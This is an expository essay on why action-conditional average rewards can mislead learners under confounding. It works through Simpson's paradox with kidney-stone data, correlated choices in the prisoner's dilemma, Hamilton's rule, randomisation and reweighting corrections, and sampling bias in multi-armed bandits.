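# When average rewards mislead learners: correlated responses and actions that are not generated independently

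## What a learner's average reward is meant to measure

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists share a simple model of how people, animals and computer programs learn from results. The learner keeps an average of the reward that followed each action, and it comes to prefer the action with the higher average. It can safely use these averages to choose its next action if its past choices had no connection with whatever else made the rewards high or low. If there was a connection, an action can have a high average without doing any good, and the worse of two actions can have the higher average.

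### The law of effect and the running average

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike gave the idea its classic form, the law of effect, in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, other things being equal, and the animal grows more likely to repeat them. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort has a greater effect. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve.

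Thorndike also explained that the other things that have to be equal are how often and how vigorously the animal has already made the response, how closely the satisfaction goes with it, and how readily this response connects with this situation. To illustrate closeness, he imagined four boxes in which a cat can free itself by turning a button. The door opens after one second in the first box, and after five, fifty and five hundred seconds in the others. The cat would form the habit fastest in the first box, he wrote, and almost certainly never in the last. The button opens the door in all four boxes, so under the law of effect learning depends largely on timing, where one might expect it to depend on causation. Thorndike wrote as though the response produces the satisfaction, but none of his conditions requires it to.

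The simplest learning rule in this tradition needs one number for each action, the average of the rewards that have followed it. The learner does not have to store the rewards themselves. Let Q(n−1) be the average over the first n−1 occasions on which the learner took the action, and let r(n) be the reward on the next one. Then

Q(n) = Q(n−1) + (1/n) × [r(n) − Q(n−1)].

The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* derives the rule from the fact that n times the new average equals n−1 times the old average plus the new reward. Dividing by n gives the update. Suppose an action brings rewards of 3, 7 and 2. The average starts at 3. The second reward raises it to 3 + (7 − 3)/2 = 5, and the third lowers it to 5 + (2 − 5)/3 = 4. If the learner's other action has an average of 4.5, the learner favours the first action after its second trial but favours the other action after the third.

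A learner that always chose the action with the higher average could drop a good action after one unlucky trial and never learn that it was good. Most versions of the rule therefore add some exploration, taking actions that do not currently look best to learn about them. For example, choosing at random one time in ten would be enough.

On Eliot Hearst's reading, Thorndike's animals automatically came to feel like making a response, without coming to expect anything. A running average is closer to a forecast, and *Learning to Act* presents it as one. Given a series of students' grades, the average so far is a reasonable prediction of the next grade. Someone who forecasts grades only watches the series, but a learner that compares the averages of two actions and then picks one has a harder task, because it must judge what each action would bring if it chose that action.

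### The prisoner's dilemma and the case for defection

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which the better choice for each player leads to a worse result for both. In the usual story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells, and each must decide whether to stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or confess (defect). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), most accounts credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row at the Rand Corporation in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about the prisoners.

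Four letters describe the payoffs. R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P the punishment for mutual defection, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects alone, and S the "sucker" payoff of a player who cooperates alone. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. Lecture slides from UC Davis, *Simpson's Paradox* (2022), use convenient numbers, with T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 0. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are then:

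| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

Defecting earns a player 2 points more than cooperating if the other player cooperates, and 3 more if the other player defects, so defection strictly dominates cooperation. Both players can reason this way and end up with 3 points each, although mutual cooperation would have given them 5 each.

The argument concerns a single meeting. When the same two people meet repeatedly, each player can reward or punish the other's earlier moves, so defecting now may lead to a worse outcome later. This does not apply when each round is with a new stranger.

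An average-reward learner seems bound to reach the same conclusion as the dominance argument, though it doesn't use that argument. Suppose strangers cooperate with probability p, whatever the learner does. Its average for defecting will settle at 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p, and its average for cooperating at 5p. The difference is 3 − p, which lies between 2 and 3 for every p. With p at one half, the averages are 5 and 2.5, the figures in the UC Davis slides. Exploring more or running longer would only strengthen the learner's evidence that defecting is better.

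Some experimental evidence fits the prediction. *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* describes experiments in which each subject played between 23 and 77 repeated games. In some treatments, the payoffs and the chance of a further round meant that cooperation could not be an equilibrium, a pattern of play from which neither player gains by departing alone. In those treatments, cooperation fell with experience and converged to levels comparable to those in one-shot games. The subjects may not have been averaging their rewards, though, because cooperation would have declined in the same way if they had slowly worked out the dominance argument.

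The calculation above uses the same p in both averages. If the strangers the learner meets when it cooperates are more cooperative than those it meets when it defects, the two averages need different values of p, and the difference is no longer 3 − p. Defection can then earn more on each trial without necessarily earning more on average. In *A New Consequence of Simpson's Paradox*, Chater, Vlaev and Grinberg (2008) report a simulation and four experiments in which cooperating had the higher average, contrary to what they describe as the usual view, that reinforcement learners must end up defecting because defection earns more on each trial.

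### Two questions about an action

A learner can look at its record to find out how well things have gone when it took an action, or to predict what would happen if it took that action. These two questions sound alike, and people rarely separate them in everyday life.

The action-conditional average reward, E[R | A=a], answers the first question. E stands for the mean, R for the reward, A for the action taken, and the bar means "given that". (R here is a reward of any size, not the payoff for mutual cooperation.) The running average estimates E[R | A=a] by averaging the rewards from the occasions on which the learner did a.

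The interventional reward, E[R | do(a)], is the mean reward that would result if someone set the action to a from outside and left everything else unchanged. Lu (2023), in *Causal Confirmation Measures*, attributes the "do" notation to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The causal effect of one action relative to another is the difference between their interventional rewards. In medicine, the "do" quantity for a treatment is what the recovery rate would be if every patient received it (*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary*, 2021).

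A medical case shows how much the two can differ. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reproduces data on 700 kidney-stone patients. Half had open surgery and half had a procedure that requires only a small puncture. The success rates were as follows.

| | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
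| Puncture | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The puncture has the better overall record, but surgery has the better record for both small and large stones, and every patient had one or the other. Small stones are easier to treat, and doctors gave the puncture mostly to patients who had them, which largely explains its 83%. Of the 350 puncture patients, 270 had small stones, compared with 87 of the 350 surgery patients.

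If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean reward is the success rate. To estimate the interventional rewards, Lu imagines the same mix of patients under both treatments. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% large ones. Surgery for everyone would succeed in 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or about 83.3% of cases. The puncture for everyone would succeed in 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8%, or about 77.9%. Surgery is 4.6 percentage points worse on the raw averages, but by this estimate its causal effect is a gain of 5.4 points.

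This pattern is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population vanishes or reverses within each of its groups. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the phenomenon to Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The reversal is possible because an overall rate is a weighted average of the group rates, and the two treatments weight the groups differently. If both treatments had the same share of small stones, no reversal could occur.

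### What makes a variable a confounder

Stone size is a confounder here because it influenced both which treatment a patient received and whether the treatment worked. The averages therefore mix its effect with the effect of the treatment. The resulting gap between average and interventional reward is called confounding. Often it makes an action look somewhat better or worse than it is without reversing a ranking.

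Definitions of confounding based only on association are too loose. Charig (1995), one of the doctors behind the kidney-stone data, quotes such a definition in a letter titled *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*. It requires a third variable strongly associated with both the exposure and the outcome. Lu gives a counterexample. Suppose a drug helps patients by lowering their blood pressure but also has a harmful side effect. If we sort patients by blood pressure after treatment, those who took the drug may do worse in both the high-pressure and low-pressure groups, yet better overall because the drug moved many of them into the low-pressure group. Blood pressure is strongly associated with both the drug and recovery, so it fits the definition. But lowering it is part of how the drug works, so correcting for it would leave that benefit out of the comparison, and the overall average is the right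 one to use. We have to know or assume what causes what to choose between the averages, because we can't work that out from the table of numbers alone.

The doctors knew how large the stones were, but a learner that tallied successes by treatment alone would not use that information. Stone size would then be a hidden variable, meaning anything that affects the reward but that the learner does not use when it sorts its experience. The other player's move in a prisoner's dilemma can be hidden in the same way. Splitting the record into groups helps only with variables that somebody has thought of and measured. Bottou and colleagues regard the unknown variables as the real problem, so they favour randomised experiments. If a coin flip decides who gets which treatment, the treatment is independent of stone size and of every other potential confounder.

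Human learners do not reliably correct for hidden variables, even after someone has pointed them out. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (2013) reviews experiments by Fiedler and colleagues on admissions to an imaginary university. Women did better than men within each graduate school but worse overall, because more of them applied to the selective school. Participants could correctly report how the schools differed, where men and women tended to apply, and how well women did within each school, but they still concluded from the totals that the university discriminated against women. In other experiments in the same review, people judging a fertiliser did take the relevant third factor into account when a visual cue marked it. People will probably often behave like average-reward learners, but not always.

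Suppose a hospital is such a learner. It follows the overall record and gives the puncture to everyone. This removes the pattern that made the puncture look good, because the extra patients include many with large stones. The success rate among new patients drops to about 77.9%. The puncture's running average starts at 82.6%, and it would take some 14,000 further patients to fall below surgery's 78.0%, which never changes because nobody is having surgery.

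In the hospital example, the averages mislead because doctors looked at the stones before choosing a treatment. Even when a learner picks its own actions without looking at a hidden variable, those actions can still be correlated with it, for instance because another player responds to the same circumstances or runs the same learning rule. When do E[R | A=a] and E[R | do(a)] differ in such cases, and what does a learner that follows E[R | A=a] then do?

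## When an average reward equals a causal effect

The difference between an action's average reward and its interventional reward depends on how strongly the learner's choices were associated with other factors that affected the reward. A short calculation gives the exact difference.

### A formula for the gap

Let H be the hidden variable, and let r(a,H) be the mean reward that action a would bring at a given value of H. In a prisoner's dilemma, H could be the other player's move, and r(a,H) would then be an entry in the payoff table. This notation assumes that H includes everything connected with the learner's choice that also affects the reward, and that the action does not change H. If H were blood pressure in Lu's drug example, the second assumption would fail because the drug lowers blood pressure.

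If someone sets the action to a from outside, H keeps its usual distribution. The interventional reward is therefore the mean of r(a,H) over all occasions:

E[R | do(a)] = E[r(a,H)].

The learner's own average covers only the occasions on which it chose a:

E[R | A=a] = E[r(a,H) | A=a].

To compare the two, let 1{A=a} be a number that equals 1 when the learner takes action a and 0 when it does anything else. The mean of this number is P(A=a), the probability of the action. Now multiply r(a,H) by it and take the mean over all occasions. Occasions on which the learner did something else contribute nothing, so

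E[r(a,H) × 1{A=a}] = P(A=a) × E[R | A=a].

The covariance of two quantities is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. In this case it is

Cov(r(a,H), 1{A=a}) = P(A=a) × E[R | A=a] − P(A=a) × E[R | do(a)].

Dividing by P(A=a) gives the gap:

E[R | A=a] − E[R | do(a)] = Cov(r(a,H), 1{A=a}) / P(A=a).

An action's average reward is too high if the learner tends to take the action when its reward happens to be high, and too low if the learner tends to take it when its reward happens to be low. For a given covariance between taking the action and its reward, the error is larger for an action that the learner rarely takes.

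When H has only two values, the gap is how much more common one value is when the action is taken than it is overall, multiplied by how much that value adds to the action's average reward. Of the kidney-stone patients who had the puncture, 77.1% had small stones, against 51.0% of all patients, a difference of 26.1 percentage points. Small stones raised the puncture's success rate by 17.9 points. Multiplying 26.1% by 17.9 points gives 4.7 points, which is the gap between the puncture's observed success rate of 82.6% and its interventional rate of 77.9%. The same calculation for surgery gives minus 5.3 points. Together the two errors come to about 10 points, enough to turn surgery's 5.4-point advantage into a 4.6-point deficit.

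The algebra holds for any two quantities. It is about causes only because r(a,H) stands for the reward the action would bring, which is an assumption about the world. In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, Okasha and Otsuka make the same point about the Price equation, an identity in evolutionary biology. Biologists often take its terms to be distinct causal processes, such as natural selection, but Okasha and Otsuka argue that this is justified only given substantive assumptions about causal structure.

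### When the gap disappears

If the action is independent of H, the covariance is zero whatever the rewards are, and the average equals the interventional reward. Independence is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a commuter drives on the coldest and hottest days and cycles on mild ones, so the choice depends on the weather. If the drive takes steadily longer as the temperature rises, and cold and hot days are equally common and equally extreme, the quick cold drives offset the slow hot ones and the average driving time is still correct.

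An average reward equals a causal effect exactly when the covariance is zero. The commuter meets this condition by luck, and a run of hot summers would make the average inaccurate. Independence is more useful in practice because it keeps the average accurate for every possible pattern of rewards, and a learner can sometimes create it deliberately.

A learner that only has to identify the better action can tolerate some error in its average rewards. The difference between two averages equals the causal effect plus the difference between their errors, so equal errors cancel. For example, suppose two types of patient are equally common. Treatment A cures 80% of the first type and 40% of the second, while treatment B cures 30% and 70%. Given to everyone, A would cure 60% and B 50%. A doctor who can often tell which treatment suits a patient gives A to three quarters of the first type and one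 quarter of the second, and gives B to the rest. The averages are now 70% for A and 60% for B. Both are 10 points too high, so the difference between them still equals the causal effect of 10 points.

The errors in the two treatments' average rewards cancel only if the treatments suit different patients. Both procedures for kidney stones work better on small stones, so if a doctor sends more of the small stones to one procedure, its average will be too high and the other's too low. The prisoner's dilemma is like the kidney stone case because a player benefits from the other's cooperation whether they cooperate or defect.

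### Two players whose choices match

Players' choices may be correlated because the players respond to the same features of a game, or because their learning rules have made them correlated over time. Sellers may happen to test prices at the same time, a hidden state may influence which actions a learner favors, or another party may predict what the learner will do. The size of the error in the averages depends on how strong the correlation is, whatever its cause.

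Suppose each of two players cooperates with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between their choices. It is 0 if the choices are independent and 1 if they always match. Score each player's move as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Each score has variance p(1 − p), so the covariance between them is ρp(1 − p), and

P(both cooperate) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

Dividing by p, the probability that the first player cooperates, gives

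P(other cooperates | I cooperate) = p + ρ(1 − p).

The first player defects while the other cooperates with probability p − p² − ρp(1 − p), or p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). Dividing by 1 − p gives

P(other cooperates | I defect) = p(1 − ρ).

The first conditional probability exceeds the second by ρ, whatever p is. With a correlation of 0.3, a player meets cooperation 30 percentage points more often when it cooperates than when it defects.

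With payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, the average reward for cooperating is 5 times the probability that the other player cooperates when one cooperates. The average for defecting is 3 plus 4 times the probability that the other player cooperates when one defects. In a 120-round example from the UC Davis slides, both players cooperate in 50 rounds, both defect in 50, and each defects alone in 10. Each player therefore cooperates in half of the rounds, and both cooperate in 5/12 of them. Solving 1/4 + ρ/4 = 5/12 gives a correlation of ρ = 2/3 between their actions.

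In the 60 rounds in which a player cooperated, the other player cooperated 50 times, so the first received 5 fifty times and 0 ten times, an average of 4.17. In the 60 rounds in which the first player defected, it received 7 ten times and 3 fifty times, an average of 3.67. Cooperation therefore averaged half a point more than defection.

The other player cooperates in half of all rounds, and setting the first player's move from outside would not change that. The interventional rewards would therefore average 2.5 for cooperation and 5 for defection. The observed average is 1.67 too high for cooperation and 1.33 too low for defection. Together, these errors total 3 points, more than defection's true advantage of 2.5.

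With p at one half, the average reward is 2.5 + 2.5ρ for cooperation and 5 − 2ρ for defection. These are equal when ρ = 5/9, so a correlation weaker than that would not have changed the ranking.

| Correlation ρ | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 1/3 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| 5/9 | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 2/3 | 4.17 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 |

In every row of the table, the interventional rewards are 2.5 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. When the correlation is between 0 and 5/9, the learner still prefers defection, though its recorded average rewards understate the advantage. Above 5/9, it prefers cooperation. A negative correlation would exaggerate the advantage of defecting.

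A correlation of 5/9 is high. With p at one half, the two players make the same choice in 78% of rounds, compared with 50% if they chose independently. In this game, a slight tendency to match would not make an average-reward learner cooperate.

### Costs, benefits and Hamilton's rule

The threshold is lower in games where cooperation is cheap. In the simplest kind of prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, with b greater than c. A player who defects pays nothing but still receives b if the other cooperates. The two averages are

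E[R | cooperate] = b[p + ρ(1 − p)] − c

E[R | defect] = bp(1 − ρ).

The average reward for cooperating minus the average for defecting is bρ − c, so cooperation has the higher average when the correlation ρ exceeds c/b. This difference does not depend on p, the overall rate of cooperation. If cooperating lowers the player's own reward by 1 and gives the other player 3, a correlation above one third is enough. The causal effect of cooperating on the player's own reward is −c at every correlation.

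In the game with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, the cost of cooperating and its benefit to the other player both depend on what the other player does. Cooperating costs 3 points against a defector and 2 against a cooperator, and it gives the other player 4 points if they defect and 5 if they cooperate. The same steps give a threshold of (3 − p)/(5 − p), which is a weighted average cost divided by a weighted average benefit. The threshold falls from 0.6 when cooperation is very rare to 0.5 when it is almost universal.

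The rule ρb > c has the same form as William Hamilton's condition for the spread of an altruistic gene, rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the recipient, and r their relatedness. Frank (2013) writes that Hamilton first expressed relatedness in terms of the genetic correlation between actor and recipient, and refined the measure in 1970. Birch and Okasha (2015) explain that r now covers any relevant genetic similarity, whatever its cause, though relatives are the usual example.

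*The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* connects the two settings. It models individuals who are born to cooperate or to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, and who meet others by a process that may favour their own type. The type with the higher expected payoff reproduces faster. The paper defines an index of how strongly individuals tend to meet their own type, and relates this index to Hamilton's theory of kin selection.

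Individuals in such a population don't choose their actions. Cooperators multiply if they do better on average than defectors, regardless of what any one of them would have earned by defecting. Average-reward learning reinforces habits in much the same way. But a learner can change its action, and if it switches to defection while everything else stays the same, it gains c.

The learner's benefit also arises differently from the one in Hamilton's own accounting, which he called inclusive fitness. There, the helper causes the benefit b, and the recipient's offspring are weighted by r. A later approach, "direct fitness", counts an individual's own offspring, including those it has because others helped. The learner's sum bρ − c resembles direct fitness, because the learner receives b from a partner whose cooperation it did not cause. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that the two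 approaches are mathematically equivalent but that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly. It draws on an analogy with causal decision theory, which ranks actions by what they would cause.

Hamilton's rule is also harder to interpret causally when costs and benefits vary with the other party's behaviour. Biologists can keep the rule exact in such cases by defining c and b as regression coefficients, the slopes of a straight-line fit to the payoffs. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* compares the regression cost with the cost that a hypothetical experiment would find, and the two differ. In the game with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0, if p is 0.2 and ρ is 2/3, a regression puts the cost of cooperating at 2.56. An experiment that set one player's move at random would find 2.8, since that player would meet defectors four times in five and lose 3 points by cooperating with each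 of them. The regression correctly identifies which average is higher but gets the cost of cooperating wrong. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* makes the related point that the rule can take extra terms to reflect such interactions and need not have the form rb > c.

### Private randomisation

A learner can restore the equality by making its action independent of H or by correcting for H afterwards. Its options depend on whether it controls the actions and on what it can observe.

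A causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects, is enough to test whether an action's average reward equals its causal effect. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) lists this test among the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus, a system for turning statements about interventions into statements about observations. In its simplest form, the test removes the arrows that leave the action. If the action and the reward are independent in the remaining diagram, the average reward observed with an action equals the average reward that would result from setting it. In a prisoner's dilemma with a common influence on both players, the averages fail this test. Even without the arrow from a player's move to its own reward, the two are still connected, because the common influence affects both players' moves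 and the other player's move affects the reward.

If a coin flip decides the move, no arrow enters the action in the causal diagram, so a common cause can't link the action to the reward. The coin has to be private, because the moves may still match if the other player can see it or if two programs draw their "random" numbers from the same source.

Occasional coin flips may not correct a learner's ranking of its actions if it averages those rounds with the rest. In the 120-round example, suppose that the learner lets a fair coin decide a tenth of its rounds, and the other player's behaviour doesn't change. The correlation drops from 2/3 to 0.6, which is still above the threshold of 5/9. Over all rounds, cooperation averages 4.0 and defection 3.8, so the learner still ranks them wrongly. It would have to randomise more than a sixth of its rounds to correct the ranking. But if it kept a separate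 tally of the rounds that the coin decided, the averages in that tally would settle at 2.5 for cooperation and 5 for defection, even with very little randomisation.

A learner can randomise actions only if it controls them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) contrasts online learning, in which an agent tries out actions itself, with off-policy learning from data that a different agent or policy produced. An off-policy learner can't randomise the actions already recorded in its data. Even a learner that can randomise may lose reward by doing so, since a coin flip between two actions picks the worse one half the time.

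### Sorting and adjusting the record

When the learner can see H, it can average each action's rewards separately for each value of H. H is constant within each group, so it cannot be correlated with the action there. If the learner in the 120-round example grouped its rounds by the other player's move, it would find that defecting earned 7 rather than 5 in one group and 3 rather than 0 in the other. Defecting is better in both groups, so the learner does not need to know the other player's move before choosing. If the better action differed between groups, the learner would have to see H before acting or work out which action is better overall.

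Sorting the rounds into groups works only if each group includes examples of each action. In the example, the first player cooperated alone in only ten rounds and defected alone in only ten, and the comparison depends on those twenty. If the correlation had been 1, there would have been no such rounds, and the learner could not have found out what reward it gets for defecting against a cooperator. A stronger correlation makes the raw averages more misleading and also leaves fewer of the rounds needed to correct them.

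The learner can get a single figure for each action by reweighting its group averages, as Lu did for the kidney-stone patients. The other player cooperated in half of all rounds, so each group average gets a weight of 0.5. The interventional reward is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 for cooperation and 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 5 for defection.

Inverse propensity weighting reaches the same result by dividing each reward by the probability of the action in the circumstances. When the other player cooperated, the first player cooperated in five sixths of rounds, so each reward of 5 counts as 6. Fifty of these, divided by all 120 rounds, give an average of 2.5 for cooperating. The first player defected against a cooperator only one time in six, so each of those ten rewards of 7 counts as 42. The fifty rewards of 3, from rounds when both players defected, count as 3.6 each. Adding these two sets of rewards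 and dividing by 120 gives an average of 5 for defecting. This method suits a learner whose choice probabilities are on record. It fails if an action ever has zero probability, as every action but the top-scoring one does under a rule that always picks the highest score.

H is often unmeasured. Liao and colleagues give the example of driving records that omit road and weather conditions. Bad conditions may affect both braking and accidents, so braking could appear to cause accidents that the conditions caused. Their method uses substitutes for the missing variable. One is an instrument, which is unrelated to H and affects the reward only through the action. Another is a proxy, a measured variable that contains some information about H.

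An instrument can be as simple as a random reminder. Suppose reminders turn a randomly chosen 40% of one player's defections in the 120-round example into cooperation, without affecting the other player. The player's cooperation rate rises from 50% to 70%, and its mean reward falls by about 0.57. Dividing the fall by the 20-point rise gives −2.83 as the effect of cooperating. The sign is right, but the effect over all rounds is −2.5. The estimate differs because the reminders changed only rounds in which the player would have defected. Its partner was usually defecting in those rounds, and cooperating lowers the player's reward more when the partner defects. An instrument measures the effect only on the occasions on which it changes the action, and a learner needs further assumptions to extend the result to other occasions.

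### A bias that more data can remove

Averages can also be wrong when every reward is independent of the choice that produced it. The standard model for studying this is the multi-armed bandit. Each action, or "arm", has a fixed distribution of rewards, and each use of an arm draws a new reward independently from that distribution. Past rewards influence which arm the learner picks but not the reward that arm gives next, so the covariance in the formula for the gap is zero in each round.

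*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that, for a broad class of learning rules that favour whichever arm has done well, an arm's observed average reward is on average lower than its true mean. The learner keeps using an arm that starts with a lucky streak, so later draws bring its average back down, but it abandons an arm that starts with an unlucky streak, so that arm's average stays low.

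Their smallest example has two arms that pay 1 or 0. The learner tries each once, then uses the arm with the better result for its third draw, choosing the first arm if they tie. Suppose each arm pays 1 half the time. With probability one quarter, the first arm pays 0 and the second pays 1, so the learner doesn't return to the first arm and its average stays at 0. Otherwise the learner draws from the first arm again, and that arm's expected average is 0.75 if it paid 1 on the first try and 0.25 if both arms paid 0. Weighting the three cases by their probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter gives an expected average of 0.4375, although the true mean is 0.5.

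Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that the bias in an arm's average reward generally equals minus the covariance between that average and the number of times the learner used the arm, divided by the expected number of uses. The formula for confounding looks somewhat similar, but its covariance is between the reward on an occasion and the choice made on that same occasion, rather than between the average of a whole history of rewards and the length of that history.

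The bias can also be positive. Someone who tosses a fair coin until the first head and then reports the share of heads will report 0.69 on average. The observed average of the arm with the best results also tends to overstate that arm's true mean. Many learners combine these practices, so the direction of the error depends on how they choose, when they stop and which average they report.

More data usually fixes the problem. In a companion paper, *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) show that an arm's average converges to its true mean if the mean is finite and the number of times the learner uses the arm grows without limit. But if the learner stops using the arm, the average can stay wrong forever. Nie and colleagues found this in simulations of a "greedy" learner, which always uses the arm with the highest average.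 The bias in its average for the best arm levelled off instead of shrinking to zero, because in some runs the learner kept using a worse arm.

Even where the bias shrinks, it can remain important for a long time relative to the other uncertainty in the data. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, studied UCB1, a widely used rule that adds a bonus to the averages of arms it has used less. They measured the bias in standard errors, the usual measure of random error in an average. For any arm other than a single best one, this relative bias falls in proportion to 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds. Going from a thousand rounds to a million would cut it by only about 30%. The bias in reward units still goes to zero, because the standard error shrinks as the learner gathers data. Exploring more reduces the bias faster but uses more rounds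 on worse arms.

More data would not fix the error in the 120-round example. If the same pattern continued for 120 million rounds, the averages would still be 4.17 and 3.67, with almost no random error. Held-out data can correct the bandit learner's bias, because the average of independent draws from the same arm is unbiased. But new rounds of the prisoner's dilemma would have the same correlation between the players' moves and give the same wrong answer.

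## Prisoner's dilemmas whose cooperativeness varies unseen

Two strangers who meet only once can still make matching moves if both respond to the particular game they are playing. Cooperation is more attractive in some prisoner's dilemmas than in others, so people who play many different ones will tend to cooperate in the same games as their partners. *A New Consequence of Simpson's Paradox* attributes the correlation between players' choices to this variation in the games, and claims that the resulting high average reward for cooperating can sustain cooperation among people who consider only their own rewards.

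The UC Davis slides illustrate the idea with "nice" and "nasty" situations. People tend to be kind in nice situations, where others are kind to them, such as within a group, and less kind in nasty ones, such as dealings between groups. Someone looking back over both kinds of situation would find that kindness usually went with good results, even though they would have done better by defecting in each situation.

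### The cooperation index

Vlaev and Chater (2006), in *Game Relativity*, measured a game's cooperativeness with an index that Rapoport and Chammah devised in 1965:

cooperation index = (R − P)/(T − S).

The numerator is what each player gains if both cooperate instead of both defecting. The denominator is the distance between the best and worst payoffs in the game. In a prisoner's dilemma the index lies between 0 and 1, and the game with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0 has an index of 2/7, or about 0.29. Vlaev and Chater used nine games with indices from 0.1 to 0.9. These are the two extremes:

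| Payoff | Index 0.1 | Index 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate (R) | 10 | 19 |
| Both defect (P) | 8 | 1 |
| Defecting alone (T) | 20 | 20 |
| Cooperating alone (S) | 0 | 0 |

In the first game, mutual cooperation is worth only 2 points more than mutual defection, and a player who defects against a cooperator doubles their reward. In the second, mutual cooperation is worth 18 points more, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 1 more point.

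Rapoport and Chammah found that cooperation rises roughly linearly with the index. *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments* reports a similar gradual rise with the ratio of benefit to cost. The index reduces four payoffs to one number and may miss something. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) call knowledge of how payoffs affect cooperation incomplete. Their three experiments had 1,993 participants in total, and in one of them they varied the payoffs independently to separate their effects. The argument about average rewards holds as long as some feature of the game raises or lowers both players' cooperation, even if the index is not the right measure of it.

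### Two games in one average

Suppose the two games in the table are equally common, and every player in a game cooperates with probability equal to that game's index. Within a game, the players choose independently. In the 0.1 game, a player who cooperates meets a cooperator one time in ten and earns 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, while a player who defects earns 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 8 = 9.2. In the 0.9 game, cooperating earns an average of 0.9 × 19 = 17.1 and defecting earns 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1 = 18.1.

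Defection earns a higher reward than cooperation in both games. But over 50 rounds of each game, the player will cooperate about 5 times in the first and 45 times in the second, so nine tenths of its cooperation happens in the second game, where rewards are higher. The average reward for cooperating is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 17.1 = 15.49. Nine tenths of its defection happens in the first game, so the average for defecting is 0.9 × 9.2 + 0.1 × 18.1 = 10.09.

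If someone set the player's move from outside, the two games would count equally for both actions, so each action's interventional reward is its average reward across the two games.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate minus defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index 0.1 | 1.00 | 9.20 | −8.20 |
| Index 0.9 | 17.10 | 18.10 | −1.00 |
| Average reward, games pooled | 15.49 | 10.09 | +5.40 |
| Interventional reward | 9.05 | 13.65 | −4.60 |

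A learner with these averages would conclude that cooperating earns it 5.4 points more than defecting, although it actually costs 4.6 points.

The correlation between the players' moves is 0.64 in this example. A player who cooperates meets a cooperator 82% of the time, while a player who defects meets one 18% of the time. When players choose independently within each game, the correlation across all games equals the variance of the cooperation rate from game to game, divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average cooperation rate. The rates here are 0.1 and 0.9, so their variance is 0.16, and 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. Two equally common games would need cooperation rates of about 9% and 91% to produce the correlation of 2/3 in the 120-round example.

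Less extreme games give a much weaker correlation. If all nine of Vlaev and Chater's games were equally common and players again cooperated at a rate equal to the index, the correlation would be only 0.27. Cooperating would average 10.4 points and defecting 11.2, a difference of 0.8, although defection's true advantage would be 4.9. A learner that followed these averages would still defect. For cooperating to average more than defecting, the games have to vary widely, or the mix has to favour games in which cooperating gives up few points.

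### Separating the partner from the payoffs

When the player moves from the 0.1 game to the 0.9 game, partners become more cooperative and the payoffs for each pair of moves change. Either change could distort the averages.

We can isolate the partner's contribution to the errors by replacing both payoff tables with their average, so that mutual cooperation always gives 14.5 and mutual defection 4.5, and leaving everyone's moves unchanged. We can isolate the payoffs' contribution by keeping the two tables but having the partner cooperate half the time in each game. The errors in the averages are then as follows.

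| Source of the error | In the average for cooperating | In the average for defecting | In the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's moves | +4.64 | −4.96 | +9.60 |
| Payoffs | +1.80 | +1.40 | +0.40 |
| Both | +6.44 | −3.56 | +10.00 |

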